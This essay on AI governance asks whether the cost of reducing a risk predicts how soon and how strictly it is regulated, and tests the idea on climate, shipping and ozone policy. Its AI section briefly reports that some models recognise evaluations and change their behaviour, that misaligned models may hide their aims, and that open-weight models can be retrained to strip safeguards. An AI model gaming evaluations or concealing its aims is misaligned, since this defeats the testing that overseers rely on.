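# Does the cost of reducing an AI risk predict whether it will be regulated?

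## The climate pattern and the prediction it suggests for AI

The cost of reducing a risk may help explain how soon and how strictly governments regulate it. This idea comes from climate policy, where governments have tended to set binding limits first in sectors with a cheap clean substitute, such as electricity, and to keep limits weak in sectors without one, such as steel, cement and aviation. If artificial intelligence (AI) follows the same pattern, governments will regulate risks with cheap, ready countermeasures sooner than risks without them, even where the second kind could do more harm.

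### What a tonne costs: electricity and cement

Abatement cost is the cost of cutting emissions by one more tonne. The IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, calculates it as the net lifetime cost of a clean option compared with a reference technology, usually the one it replaces. Suppose a gas plant supplies power at $60 per megawatt hour and emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each megawatt hour. A wind farm that supplies the same power for $33 saves $27 and avoids 0.4 tonnes, so its abatement cost is minus $67.50 a tonne.

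The gas plant is invented, but the wind price comes from *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, the latest cost survey by the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), which gives global averages of $33 for onshore wind and $44 for solar. According to a Balkan Green Energy News (2026) report on the survey, more than 90% of the large renewable projects commissioned in 2025 produced power for less than the cheapest new fossil plants in their markets. These prices somewhat understate the full cost of wind and solar because they leave out the cost of fitting a variable supply into the grid, which the IPCC expected to stay modest until 2030.

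Cement is the costly case because much of its carbon dioxide comes from limestone rather than fuel. A kiln heats the limestone until it splits into carbon dioxide and lime, which is used to make cement. The European Commission Joint Research Centre's *Cement factsheet* (2026) puts the carbon dioxide from this reaction at 526 kg per tonne of clinker, the intermediate product that plants grind into cement. Fuel adds another 282 kg on the EU average. A kiln whose heat source emitted no carbon dioxide would therefore still emit about 65% of what it does now.

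Eliminating that remainder mostly means capturing the gas and storing it underground, which costs EUR 60 to 170 per tonne according to the JRC. The first commercial cement plant to do this started up only recently, in Norway. *Decarbonizing Cement* (Wagner, Hoyos and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar range of $60 to $190, but one of its tables lists $167 to $364 for 2030, so these estimates are uncertain. In one of the trajectories the JRC reviewed, production costs in 2050 are more than double today's.

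Even in cement, not all emissions are expensive to cut. Wagner and colleagues estimate that efficiency measures, other fuels and partial substitutes for clinker could remove up to about 45% of them, and that much of this would save money. The burden falls on producers, while the IPCC says that cleaner basic materials would raise prices very little for final consumers, because materials make up a small part of what consumers pay for.

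A hard-to-abate sector is an industry that cannot yet cut its emissions cheaply with mature technology. IRENA lists six: heavy-duty trucks, shipping, aviation, iron and steel, chemicals, and cement. A sector can stop being hard to abate as its technology matures and gets cheaper. According to IRENA's *Accelerating the transformation*, battery trucks have a feasible path to matching diesel on cost in the short to medium term, while synthetic fuels will probably keep a high premium.

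The label is also ambiguous. Insurance Journal (2024) offers three readings: the technology does not exist, the technology costs too much, or the sector finds it difficult to cut emissions because regulation is lacking. On the third reading, weak regulation explains the difficulty instead of resulting from it. *Hard-to-abate*, a report on steel and cement, calls the term ill-defined and says industry members use it to argue against having to cut emissions quickly. AI developers have a similar interest in describing a safeguard as expensive.

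### From climate to AI

The environmental law scholar Eric Biber offers a mechanism for the claim that restrictions follow cheap substitutes. In Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step*, he describes how subsidies drive investment, investment lowers the cost of clean technology, and lower costs make deeper cuts politically easier. The new industry then lobbies for more, a loop that the political scientist Nina Kelsey named the "green spiral". Public money comes before cheap technology in this account, so the claim covers only restrictions (binding limits and bans) and is compatible with heavy government spending beforehand. Cost is also one of at least four kinds of barrier to stricter climate policy, along with distributional effects, according to an article Biber co-wrote that Legal Planet's *What stands in the way becomes the way* summarises.

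Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, an essay from the early months of public alarm about chatbots, applies the claim to AI. Its example is watermarking AI-generated content, which legislators could make compulsory only if a robust method existed. The essay also gives reasons to distrust the analogy. Clean power eventually became cheaper than coal, but safe AI is unlikely ever to become cheaper than unsafe AI, so reluctant firms will not adopt it to save money. According to the essay, AI safety will also cost a trivial amount compared with the trillions that climate mitigation requires. If that is right, the costs of reducing different AI risks may differ too little to influence legislators.

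Most later comparisons of the two fields have not sorted AI risks by how much they cost to reduce. For example, a 2026 article from Resources for the Future, a research institute, draws four lessons for AI from energy policy, on catastrophic risk, local consent, profit sharing and help for displaced workers.

Mitigation means any measure that lowers the probability or the harm of an AI risk. Mitigation cost is the money, computing, delay and forgone benefits that the measure involves, relative to the risk it removes. This is broader than the IPCC's cost metric, which counts only money. A mature mitigation is one that firms already use at scale, with known performance and an agreed way to check that they have applied it. Where no mature mitigation exists, a developer can still choose abstention, which means declining to train, deploy or release a model. The equivalent for cement would be making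 less of it.

### Four risks and their countermeasures

Generative AI systems produce images, voices, video and text that people can mistake for the real thing. Scammers can clone a voice to ask a relative for money, and a fabricated video can show a candidate saying things they never said. Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) describes a wider worry that such content erodes trust in public information. The usual response is content labelling, which identifies AI output with a visible notice or a machine-readable mark. According to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), the EU's voluntary code combines two kinds of machine-readable mark: digitally signed metadata (a tamper-evident record attached to the file) and watermarks that people cannot perceive but a detector can find.

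Misuse by anonymous customers is a different problem, because the output does damage whether or not anyone knows where it came from. Someone might order the DNA of a dangerous virus from a company that makes genes to specification, rent enough computing power to train a harmful model, or ask a commercial AI service for help with a cyberattack. Customer verification means checking who a customer is, and sometimes what they intend, before selling a sensitive product or service. Banks have long done this under the name "know your customer". It works only where customers have to go through a seller to get the product. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) identifies properties of computing hardware that put sellers in this position, including suppliers' ability to exclude users and a concentrated supply chain.

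A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend. Misalignment is more dangerous in a more capable model, which can pursue an unwanted aim more competently and may hide it. Tests can mislead because, as AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) reports, some models can tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Misalignment has no countermeasure comparable to a label or an identity check. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists the basic pieces as research to be done: defining workable red lines, keeping a model's written reasoning accurate enough for monitoring, and verifying that AI systems that supervise other AI systems are trustworthy.

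An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify because its developer has published its weights, the trained numbers that determine its behaviour. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* says that such models enable research and widen access to powerful tools, but warns that nobody can contain them after release. Users can retrain a model to bypass its safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw copies or see how people use them. The Singapore document calls for research on safeguards that survive deliberate retraining, on making models reliably "unlearn" dangerous capabilities, and on tracing harmful models in circulation. Until that research succeeds, the only dependable measure is not to release the weights, which means giving up everything useful that people would have done with them.

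Misuse of open weights and misuse by anonymous customers can lead to the same harm, such as a biological weapon. A company can refuse a customer when it runs the model on its own servers, but it can't control who uses weights it has published. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reflects this difference by covering open-weight models under risk management and biological and cyber misuse under risks.

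### Levels of obligation

Comparing laws on such different subjects requires a common scale of strictness. The one below has six levels.

| Level | What the law requires | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing specific to the risk | Climbing a ladder at home |
| Voluntary | Nothing, but firms may commit to a standard | A shop joins a trade association's code of conduct |
| Disclosure | Telling people something | The ingredients list on packaged food |
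| Process and audit | Following set steps, keeping records and submitting to checks | A listed company's audited accounts |
| Performance standard | Reaching a measurable result | Exhaust limits for new cars |
| Prohibition | Not doing the thing at all | The ban on leaded petrol for cars |

The levels are ordered but not evenly spaced, and they don't account for the size of fines or how strictly inspectors enforce the rules. When an arrangement combines voluntary and binding rules, the scorer has to choose which to score. For example, Jones Day expects the EU's voluntary labelling code to become a reference point for showing compliance with a binding duty in the EU's AI Act. The duty determines the level in this case, because the code only helps firms meet it.

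The climate pattern may not transfer simply to AI. A performance standard requires a way to measure performance, which misalignment research has not settled. Prohibition requires much less, because it compels abstention and needs no new safeguard. A government that lost patience with a risk that is expensive to reduce could therefore go from the bottom of the scale to the top without passing through the middle.

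### Three versions of the prediction

The weakest version of the prediction is that risks that cost more to reduce are regulated later. Legislators would regulate labelling and identity checks before misalignment and open weights, though the later rules might be just as strict. A binding duty on misalignment or open-weight release would count against this version if it took effect before, or at the same time as, the same jurisdiction's labelling and identity rules. Legislators can't regulate a risk before anyone has noticed it, so the delay should be measured from when the risk was recognised to when the duty applies.

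A state might regulate misalignment early but require only disclosure. That would contradict the prediction that states delay regulating risks that are expensive to reduce. It would support a different prediction, that on any given date these risks carry weaker obligations than risks that are cheap to reduce. December 2026 is a convenient date to compare them, because the EU's labelling duty then extends to systems that were on the market before August. If the obligations were equally strict, or stricter for a risk that is expensive to reduce, that would count against the second prediction.

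The strongest version of the prediction is regulatory neglect, a lasting gap between the expected harm of a risk and the level of obligation the law imposes on it. In its simplest form, this means no binding law at all, and one binding duty aimed at the risk refutes it. The full definition is harder to test. A duty to publish a safety policy could still be neglect if the harm is mass death, and because there is no agreed estimate of the harm, someone who believes in neglect could always find a gap. Binding duties at the level of process and audit or above should still count against the claim, as should levels of obligation that rise within a few years as evidence of harm accumulates.

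All three versions assume that labelling and customer verification are cheap and mature and that the countermeasures to misalignment and open-weight misuse are not. This classification is itself a hypothesis. The Second Thoughts essay used watermarking as its example of a fix that did not yet exist in robust form, which would make labelling a costly case, at least at the time. Banks know how to check a customer's identity, but it is harder for a gene synthesis company to find out what a customer intends. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) argues more generally that the technical tools for carrying out AI policy proposals are often lacking. Like cement, misalignment may have a portion that is cheap to address, through some monitoring and testing that developers could do immediately, and a remainder that nobody knows how to remove.

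Any check of the sorting has to judge a countermeasure's cost and maturity independently of whether the law requires it. Otherwise a countermeasure will look cheap because some government has required it, and the prediction will seem confirmed whether or not it is true. The check also has to consider dates, because if legislators made labelling compulsory before it worked reliably, the early labelling laws are evidence against the cost explanation.

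## How far climate rules have followed the cost of cutting emissions

Governments regulate carbon more heavily in electricity than in heavy industry, as the cost explanation predicts. The difference is large in the European Union but much smaller in most other places. Some sectors don't follow this pattern. Motorists pay more per tonne than anyone else, mainly because governments have long relied on fuel taxes for revenue. Shipping companies in Europe started paying for their emissions while clean fuel was still expensive.

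### What governments charge for a tonne

The broadest comparison of sectors comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Its economists calculate an effective carbon rate, which is the total a government charges on a tonne of emissions through carbon taxes, fuel taxes and the price of permits that firms in an emissions trading system must hand in for every tonne they emit. The OECD's *Effective Carbon Rates in 2023* (2025) covers 79 countries, in which 44% of greenhouse gas emissions carried some charge and about 16% carried more than EUR 30 a tonne.

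A carbon price is hard to place on the six-level scale of obligation because a firm can pay it and keep emitting, but it allows very different sectors to be compared in a single unit. The EU averages below count free permits at a price of zero.

| Sector | Share of emissions that carried a charge in 2023, 79 countries | Average charge in the EU, EUR per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Road transport | 94% | 207 |
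| Electricity | 77% | 82 |
| Off-road transport (rail, pipelines, domestic flights and shipping) | 56% | 31 |
| Buildings | Over a third | 56 |
| Industry (energy use only) | 29% | 22 |
| Methane, nitrous oxide, fluorinated gases and carbon dioxide from industrial processes | 3% | – |

Electricity and industry are the most useful pair to compare because each produces about 36% of the carbon dioxide from energy use. European power stations and factories face the same permit price, which averaged EUR 84 in 2023, but power stations buy almost all their permits, while factories got 78% of theirs free. A factory that emits 100 tonnes and receives 78 free permits buys the other 22 for about EUR 1,850, or roughly EUR 18 for each tonne it emits. Cutting one more tonne would still save it EUR 84, so free permits don't weaken the incentive to make small cuts. But they remove most of the bill, and the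 OECD uses the average charge per tonne to measure a firm's incentive to invest in long-term decarbonisation.

The 2023 permit price was within the JRC's cost range for capturing and storing a cement kiln's carbon dioxide, but the average industrial charge was far below that range.

Across all 79 countries, electricity and industry differ more in the share of emissions that carry a charge than in how high the charge is. The charge on an additional tonne averaged EUR 9 in electricity and EUR 8 in industry, or EUR 5 and EUR 3 after accounting for free permits. China explains much of this, because it produces about 48% of the sample's electricity emissions, its permits cost only about EUR 8, and it gave them all to power stations free. High charges were more common in industry, where about 9% of emissions carried more than EUR 30 a tonne, compared with a little over 4% in electricity. Australia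 is an exception because its trading system covers 88% of industrial emissions and 1% of those from electricity, although free permits reduced the average industrial charge to zero.

The figure for industry also leaves out the emissions that are hardest to cut. The OECD puts the carbon dioxide that limestone releases in cement kilns in the table's last row, with methane and other gases. Industrial processes produce about 23% of the emissions in that row, and only about 3% of the row's emissions carry a charge. Even if all the priced emissions came from industrial processes, only about one in seven tonnes of process emissions would carry a charge. This fits the cost explanation better than the comparison of average rates does, though the process figure also includes gases unrelated to cement.

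### Trade, revenue and measurement as rival explanations

Power stations and steelworks differ in their exposure to trade as well as in the cost of cutting emissions. Steel can be shipped, so a government that charges its steelmakers the full permit price may lose production to a country that charges nothing. The OECD lists trade exposure as one ground for giving permits away, along with a sector's energy intensity, its market structure and the maturity of the trading system. Trade exposure and abatement cost both predict lenient treatment of European factories, so the EU averages don't show which explanation is right. Neither explains why China gives free permits to power stations, which have a cheap substitute and little foreign competition. A more plausible reason is that China's national trading system is still young, having started in 2021.

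Road transport has the highest rates for a different reason. Most of the charge comes from taxes on diesel and petrol, which the OECD links to a historically broad tax base and the need for revenue. These taxes are therefore weak evidence that cheap electric cars led to strict rules. Average fuel taxes also fell in real terms between 2018 and 2023, from EUR 68 to EUR 55 a tonne in the 71 countries with data for both years, while permit prices rose from EUR 13 to EUR 20. Governments mainly trying to cut emissions would have had little reason to let fuel taxes fall as electric cars improved. Canada went further and abolished its federal fuel charge in April 2025, according to H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen*.

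Agriculture is at the other extreme. None of the 79 countries charged for farm methane or nitrous oxide in 2023, though farming is the largest source of emissions other than carbon dioxide from energy use. Some of those emissions may be cheap to cut, so agriculture may not be an example of a costly sector with weak rules. Farm emissions are also hard to tax because they come from a very large number of animals and fields, which makes them hard to measure.

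These comparisons cover only domestic aviation and shipping, because the OECD's *Effective carbon rates methodology* excludes fuel for international flights and voyages. Where trading systems cover aviation, governments have generally given airlines a large share of their permits for free, as they have with factories.

### Which sectors governments regulated first

Carbon prices are only one kind of climate rule. In *Twenty years of climate policy*, Nascimento, Kuramochi and colleagues (2021) listed 50 policy options and checked which ones the G20 economies had in force between 2000 and 2019. They counted the EU as one country, which gave them 16 economies.

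The typical country adopted its first electricity policy in the same year as its first climate policy of any kind. Land transport followed half a year later, industry after one year, buildings after a year and a half, and agriculture and forestry after two and a half. The one-year delay for industry is in the direction the cost explanation predicts, but it is short. The difference is larger among the slowest countries. At the 95th percentile, industry policy came almost nine years after a country's first climate policy, compared with three years for electricity.

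But cheap substitutes can't explain why governments adopted climate policies for electricity first. Nascimento and colleagues attribute the early lead to a wave of feed-in tariffs, which guarantee a price for renewable power, and renewable portfolio standards, which require suppliers to include a share of it. Governments introduced these in the early 2000s, when wind and solar power cost far more than they do now. The tariffs are subsidies, which Biber expects to come before cheap technology. The portfolio standards are binding rules, so they are harder to reconcile with the claim that restrictions come only after a cheap substitute exists.

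The content of the policies fits the cost explanation better than their timing does. By the end of 2019, all 16 governments had policies to support renewable electricity. Only two directly encouraged factories to switch from burning fossil fuels to electricity or hydrogen, and only four supported carbon capture or removal for industry. Seven had policies aimed at agricultural emissions. Yet only Canada had a plan to phase out coal and oil in electricity and heat, and all 16 still supported efficiency improvements in fossil-fuel power plants. Germany, Italy, France and the UK had set end dates for coal, but the study didn't count them because the EU as a whole had not set one. So where a cheap substitute existed, governments promoted it quickly but were slow to ban what it replaced. The study is a limited test of strictness because it records only whether a policy exists, and it leaves out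 aviation and shipping.

Recent carbon pricing has mostly spread in the expected order, from power stations to heavy industry. China's national system began with power stations. Its extension to aluminium, cement and steel would raise the share of emissions under carbon pricing to an estimated 34% in 2025 in a subset of the countries that the OECD analyses. The OECD also reports a move towards systems that limit emissions per unit of output instead of total emissions, which holds down firms' costs. India may have reversed the order. Down To Earth's *India among biggest new carbon markets* describes India's trading scheme, launched in 2026, as covering seven sectors and around 490 industries. If power stations are not among them, India has priced heavy industry first.

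Worldwide coverage is still partial and prices are low. The World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026) counts 87 carbon pricing policies, which apply to just over 29% of global emissions at an average of nearly $21 a tonne. Its *Global carbon pricing mobilizes over 100 billion for public budgets* (2025) estimated that carbon prices reached about half of emissions from power and industry combined. In the OECD's 2023 numbers, trading systems covered 59% of the carbon dioxide from electricity but only 15% of that from industrial energy use.

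### Shipping: from reporting to paying

Shipping is on IRENA's list of hard-to-abate sectors, and EU lawmakers regulated it in stages. The first, Regulation (EU) 2015/757 of 29 April 2015, set up a system for monitoring, reporting and verifying ships' emissions. According to the European Commission, companies have had to report fuel use and emissions since 2018 for voyages to, from and between ports in the European Economic Area, which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

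Payment came much later. A 2023 reform extended the trading system to large ships from 1 January 2024, and the European Commission phased in the bill:

| Year in which companies hand in permits | Emissions they have to cover |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 40% of 2024 emissions |
| 2026 | 70% of 2025 emissions |
| 2027 onwards | All reported emissions |

The first deadline was in September 2025, more than seven years after reporting began and ten years after the monitoring law. On the six-level scale, shipping spent those years between "disclosure" and "process and audit", because outsiders had to verify the reports but nobody had to cut emissions or pay for them. Smaller ships are now going through the same stages. According to an article on illuminem, vessels of 400 to 5,000 gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's internal volume, have reported their emissions since 2025, and the EU expected to decide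 during 2026 whether to charge them.

Part of the delay was practical, because regulators can't charge for emissions nobody has measured. Some reporting had to come first even if clean fuel had been cheap. Reporting alone did not bring emissions down. The roughly 12,700 monitored ships emitted 144.9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, the most since monitoring started. Emissions then fell by around 3% in 2025, according to the EU climate directorate, as reported in Shipping Australia's *EU ETS cuts maritime emissions by 3% compared with 2024, EU says* (2026). Changes in trade could explain one year's fall as easily as the carbon price could.

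The EU began charging shipping companies for their emissions before clean fuel was cheap, which weakens the claim that sectors with costly abatement escape binding rules. It is also some evidence for the trade explanation, which predicts that governments can charge an industry with little exposure to untaxed rivals. Shipping companies owe permits based on where their ships call, so a foreign company on the same route pays the same price. Some exposure remains because some ships can move a stop to a port just outside the EU.

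Governments at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, have made much less progress in regulating the same industry. In April 2025 they approved a draft framework that combined stricter fuel standards with a price on greenhouse gases, for ships that produce over 85% of the sector's emissions. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), a group led by the United States and Saudi Arabia blocked the framework's formal launch later that year, and delegates approved a weaker text in December 2026. PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026) reports that the rules should take effect 16 months after adoption, which means 2028 at the earliest.

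Clean marine fuel costs about the same whether the EU or the IMO writes the rule, so cost can't explain why the EU acted and the IMO did not. The two bodies differ in who has to agree, and a coalition of oil producers has far more influence among the IMO's 176 member states than over EU legislation.

### Methyl bromide: a ban with exemptions

The Montreal Protocol is a treaty to protect the ozone layer rather than the climate, but its parties left an unusually detailed record of how they treated users who had no substitute for a controlled chemical. Methyl bromide, a gas that kills pests in soil, stored crops and buildings, also destroys ozone. Governments added it to the treaty in 1992, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). Industrialised countries had to end production and consumption in 2005 and developing countries in 2015.

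The parties allowed exceptions for "critical" uses. A country had to apply for each one, and the treaty's expert panel checked whether a technically and economically feasible alternative existed. If one did, the panel could recommend less than the country had requested, or nothing. For 2008, countries asked for 8,298 tonnes and the parties granted 6,990.

The exemptions were large at first. Down To Earth (2004) reported that industrialised countries had obtained over 12,500 tonnes for 2005 and then another 2,600, on the grounds that no economically viable substitute existed. The later figures come from the expert panel TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024), except the last, which comes from the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8*.

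| Year of use | Tonnes exempted |
|---|---|
| 2005 | Over 15,100 |
| 2007 | 9,161 |
| 2009 | 5,255 |
| 2011 | 2,343 |
| 2013 | 611 |
| 2015 | 745 |
| 2017 | 290 |
| 2020 | 83 |
| 2024 | 3.9 |
| 2025 | 2.85 |

The small rise in 2015 coincides with the start of the ban in developing countries, which could then apply for exemptions too. The United States received most of the early tonnage. According to *2010 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide*, the US authorisation for 2005 was 37% of a baseline of about 25,500 tonnes, or roughly 9,400 tonnes. By 2009 the US share of the shrinking total was about four-fifths. American growers may have had unusually few alternatives to methyl bromide, but the large US share could also reflect the government's bargaining power.

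The last 2.85 tonnes of methyl bromide went to a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island in Canada. Its exemption had stayed at about 5 tonnes a year from 2011 to 2022, which shows how long a single difficult use can last. Canada then promised not to apply for an exemption for 2026. *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?* (2025) reports that in June 2025 Canada's pesticide regulator cancelled the use of methyl bromide on soil before planting.

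TEAP warns that the decline may not be entirely due to a switch to alternatives, because some users may have drawn on old stocks. It thinks unreported stocks could still total about 1,000 tonnes. Even so, a fall of more than 99.9% in twenty years means the exemptions did not become permanent loopholes.

Another methyl bromide exemption has lasted. The ban has never applied to quarantine and pre-shipment treatment, in which exporters and importers fumigate goods to keep pests from crossing borders. UNEP's *Methyl bromide* explains that countries have to report this use but do not have to reduce it. Consumption has stayed at about 10,000 tons a year for over 25 years, according to NAPPO, the North American Plant Protection Organization, although use per unit of trade may have fallen. The yearly total is about 3,500 times the amount allowed under the final critical-use exemption.

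A lack of substitutes is part of the reason, and NAPPO still urges countries to look for them. But the rules also differed. Growers had to show every year that they still had no alternative, while quarantine users only had to be counted. The cost of a substitute can explain why a use first received an exemption, but it explains less well why some exemptions shrank almost to nothing and another did not.

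### Fits and exceptions

The table sorts the cases by the cost of cutting emissions and the strictness of the rules. It leaves out road fuel, because the high tax has other purposes, and agriculture, because the cost is too uncertain to classify.

| | Strict rules | Weak rules |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to cut | EU electricity; methyl bromide where substitutes existed | Oil and gas methane; coal power in most of the G20 up to 2019 |
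| Costly to cut | Aviation-fuel mandates; EU shipping since 2024 | EU heavy industry, after free permits; shipping under the IMO; quarantine uses of methyl bromide |

The cost explanation predicts the cases in the top left and bottom right. Methane from oil and gas is an exception, because companies can often cut it cheaply by selling the gas they capture, yet producers have resisted rules, and Nascimento and colleagues list methane from fossil fuel extraction as a policy gap. Aviation is the opposite exception. In 2025 the EU began requiring suppliers to blend sustainable fuel into jet fuel, though the sustainable fuel still cost far more than kerosene.

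The cases include every combination of low or high cost and strict or weak rules, so risks that are cheap to reduce don't always get strict rules, and expensive ones sometimes do. These cases don't show how strong the tendency is, because there are only a few and they weren't chosen at random. The cost labels are also rough. A better test would compare the charge on emissions in each sector with a marginal abatement cost curve, which ranks possible cuts by price, for the year the rule took effect.

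The record best supports the prediction that, at any given time, risks that cost more to reduce carry weaker obligations. European factories pay about a quarter of what power stations pay per tonne emitted, a far larger share of electricity emissions than of industrial emissions carries a charge worldwide, and few G20 governments push factories to switch fuels. I consider this moderate support at most, because exposure to trade predicts much of the same pattern and the world average rates for the two sectors are nearly equal.

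The evidence that sectors face rules later when cutting their emissions costs more is weaker. Shipping and China's heavy industry fit this pattern, but the typical G20 country took only a year longer to adopt its first industry policy than its first electricity policy, and some early electricity rules came before renewable power was cheap.

Regulators have not generally neglected emissions that are costly to cut. The parties to the Montreal Protocol banned methyl bromide before every user had a substitute, and the EU went from counting ships' emissions to charging for them within a decade. Gaps remain in quarantine fumigation and global shipping, but in both cases the design of the rule or the number of governments that had to agree mattered as well as cost. The shipping case suggests that an early AI law requiring only disclosure is not proof of neglect, since a stricter one may follow.

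## Why a cheap fix makes a rule more likely

A cheap fix could lead to a rule in several ways. Firms have less reason to fight a rule that costs them little, legislators find it easier to require something that already exists, and the fix's sellers lobby for a law that would bring them customers. Regulators also need a way to check compliance, and a mature fix often comes with one, but this is separate from its price. Causation also runs the other way, because some rules have made expensive fixes cheap.

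### Opposition from the firms that pay

Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2018), in *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency*, developed a model of how governments can tighten climate policy in stages. Their 2017 working paper explains why strict rules are hard to pass at first. The costs often fall on a few well-organised groups, such as energy-intensive industries, while the benefits are spread across the world and over generations. Those groups can organise to block a law more easily than the many people who benefit can organise to pass it. If the fix is cheaper, the groups have less to lose and so less reason to spend money on lobbying.

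In Germany, the rising cost of supporting renewable power drew heavy public criticism. Electricity customers paid for this support through a surcharge, which rose from about EUR 36 per megawatt hour in 2012 to about EUR 53 in 2013, and the government reformed the scheme in 2014. Energy-intensive companies also complained that higher electricity prices would make them less competitive. By 2016 more than 2,100 companies, which used about a quarter of the country's electricity, were at least partly exempt from the surcharge. According to Pahle and colleagues, observers widely credit these exemptions with keeping the scheme ambitious.

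A government can therefore pass an expensive rule by sparing the firms most able to block it, as the EU did when it gave factories free permits. This mechanism depends on the cost to those firms, which may be much lower than the total cost.

For AI, this predicts that developers will resist a duty to delay or withhold a model more than a duty to label output, and that expensive rules will contain exemptions for influential firms. However, a large developer might welcome an expensive rule that it can afford and its smaller rivals can't.

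### Something specific to require

The political scientist John Kingdon published a theory of policy change in 1984, based on his study of US federal health and transport policy. *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* (Cairney and Jones, 2016) lists three things that must come together at the same moment for policy to change: attention to a problem, an available solution, and politicians with a motive and an opportunity to adopt it. Attention moves quickly from issue to issue, while solutions take years to develop. Experts propose an idea, and others gradually modify it until its technical feasibility, values and expected cost are acceptable. Advocates therefore prepare solutions and wait for a problem those solutions could solve.

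Most "windows of opportunity" for policy change close before anyone can use them, according to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016). Legislators may therefore have little time to act after an AI accident, and they would probably choose whatever measure was ready, even if it suited the accident poorly.

A solution in Kingdon's sense is a workable proposal, which may involve no new technology. Legislators can require a developer to publish a safety policy even when they can't require its model to be aligned. They can also ban conduct without relying on a watermark or detector. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that nearly all US states prohibit sexual deepfakes of people who have not consented. The lack of a technical fix therefore predicts what kind of rule legislators will adopt more clearly than whether they will adopt one.

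Kingdon's theory is more useful for describing cases than for testing predictions. Cairney and Jones say that researchers can apply it to nearly any place, time or policy, and they cite a review of 311 applications that found most of them superficial. Because the theory is so flexible, researchers can use it to explain a law after it passes even if the theory did not predict it.

Under some laws, an agency can require a fix only if it is feasible. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, has to adopt the most protective "feasible" standard for toxic substances. In a 1981 case about cotton dust in textile mills, the U.S. Supreme Court held that "feasible" means "capable of being done", so OSHA did not have to show that the benefits exceeded the costs. Lower courts have split feasibility into technological and economic parts. Under this test, a high cost blocks a rule only if it makes compliance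 unachievable.

US pollution law gives cost more weight. Section 111 of the Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to base limits on the best system of emission reduction that has been "adequately demonstrated", taking cost into account. In 2024 EPA based its limits for two categories of power plant on capturing 90% of their carbon dioxide. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, called for repeal, arguing that nobody had demonstrated 90% capture at scale. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law replied that the agency's new reading of "adequately demonstrated" conflicted with case law, and that experience at early projects such as Boundary Dam and Petra Nova had already made further cost reductions possible.

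The repeal campaign also shows that feasibility is only a partial explanation. The unproven carbon-capture technology gave opponents a legal argument, but they also sought to end rules that didn't depend on it. EPA (2025) mainly proposed to find that power plants do not contribute significantly to dangerous air pollution, which would remove every greenhouse gas standard for them. It offered the narrower repeal, which covered the carbon-capture standards, as an alternative. Harvard EELP's *EPA's Proposal to Eliminate Power Sector GHG Regulations* (2025) argues that the agency's legal reasoning departed even from that of the first Trump administration. In September 2026 EPA issued a final partial repeal and, on the same day, a supplemental proposal to remove the sector's greenhouse gas rules.

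### Firms that sell the fix

Nina Kelsey describes a "green spiral" in which companies want stricter rules because they sell what the rules require. Germany's renewable energy law of 2000 created a protected market for such companies. Solar power needed support of around EUR 500 per megawatt hour at the time, and the law directed the money to manufacturers and investors outside the big utilities, which were reluctant to change. As costs fell and the new industry grew, Germany raised its 2020 target for renewable electricity from 20% to 30%, then added a target of at least 80% by 2050. In California, green businesses helped defend the state's climate laws against a ballot initiative in 2010.

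*Policy Sequencing toward Decarbonization* (Meckling, Sterner and Wagner, 2017) finds the same order in California and the EU, where support for clean industries helped build a constituency for later carbon policy. It also warns that companies can capture excessive subsidies and that policy can get stuck with an inferior technology. The equivalent danger in AI is that sellers of watermarks or identity checks persuade legislators to require their product when something else would work better.

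Some fixes strengthen established companies instead of creating a new lobby. *Technology as a driver of climate and energy politics* (Schmidt and Sewerin, 2017) contrasts solar panels, which can disrupt established energy companies, with carbon capture, which strengthens them. Misalignment research may resemble carbon capture. If the main advances come from frontier developers, those advances will strengthen companies that already have reasons to resist strict rules. Independent auditors and testing firms would be the exception, since compulsory audits create work for them.

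The only dependable way to reduce the risks of open-weight models is not to release them. Nobody sells that as a product, but companies that sell access to closed models would gain customers if a law stopped their rivals from giving models away. A risk can therefore have a business lobby in favour of regulation even when reducing it would require society to give up a great deal.

The best statistical evidence on sequencing comes from *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing* (Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, 2022), which covers G20 economies and other large emitters that had a national carbon tax or trading system by the end of 2020. These countries adopted carbon pricing after all or almost all other types of climate policy, and moving from the other types to pricing took 5 to 18 years on average. Countries with more climate policies in place also tended to set higher carbon prices.

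This sequence fits the idea that earlier policies remove obstacles to stricter ones, but it doesn't show which obstacle they removed. Cheaper technology, a stronger green lobby and more capable regulators would each produce the same order. The sample also leaves out five early adopters of carbon pricing (Norway, Sweden, Finland, Poland and Denmark) because the data on their other policies were incomplete. Omitting them may make the sequence look more regular than it was. Schmidt and Sewerin say that research has not yet established causal links between technological change and climate politics.

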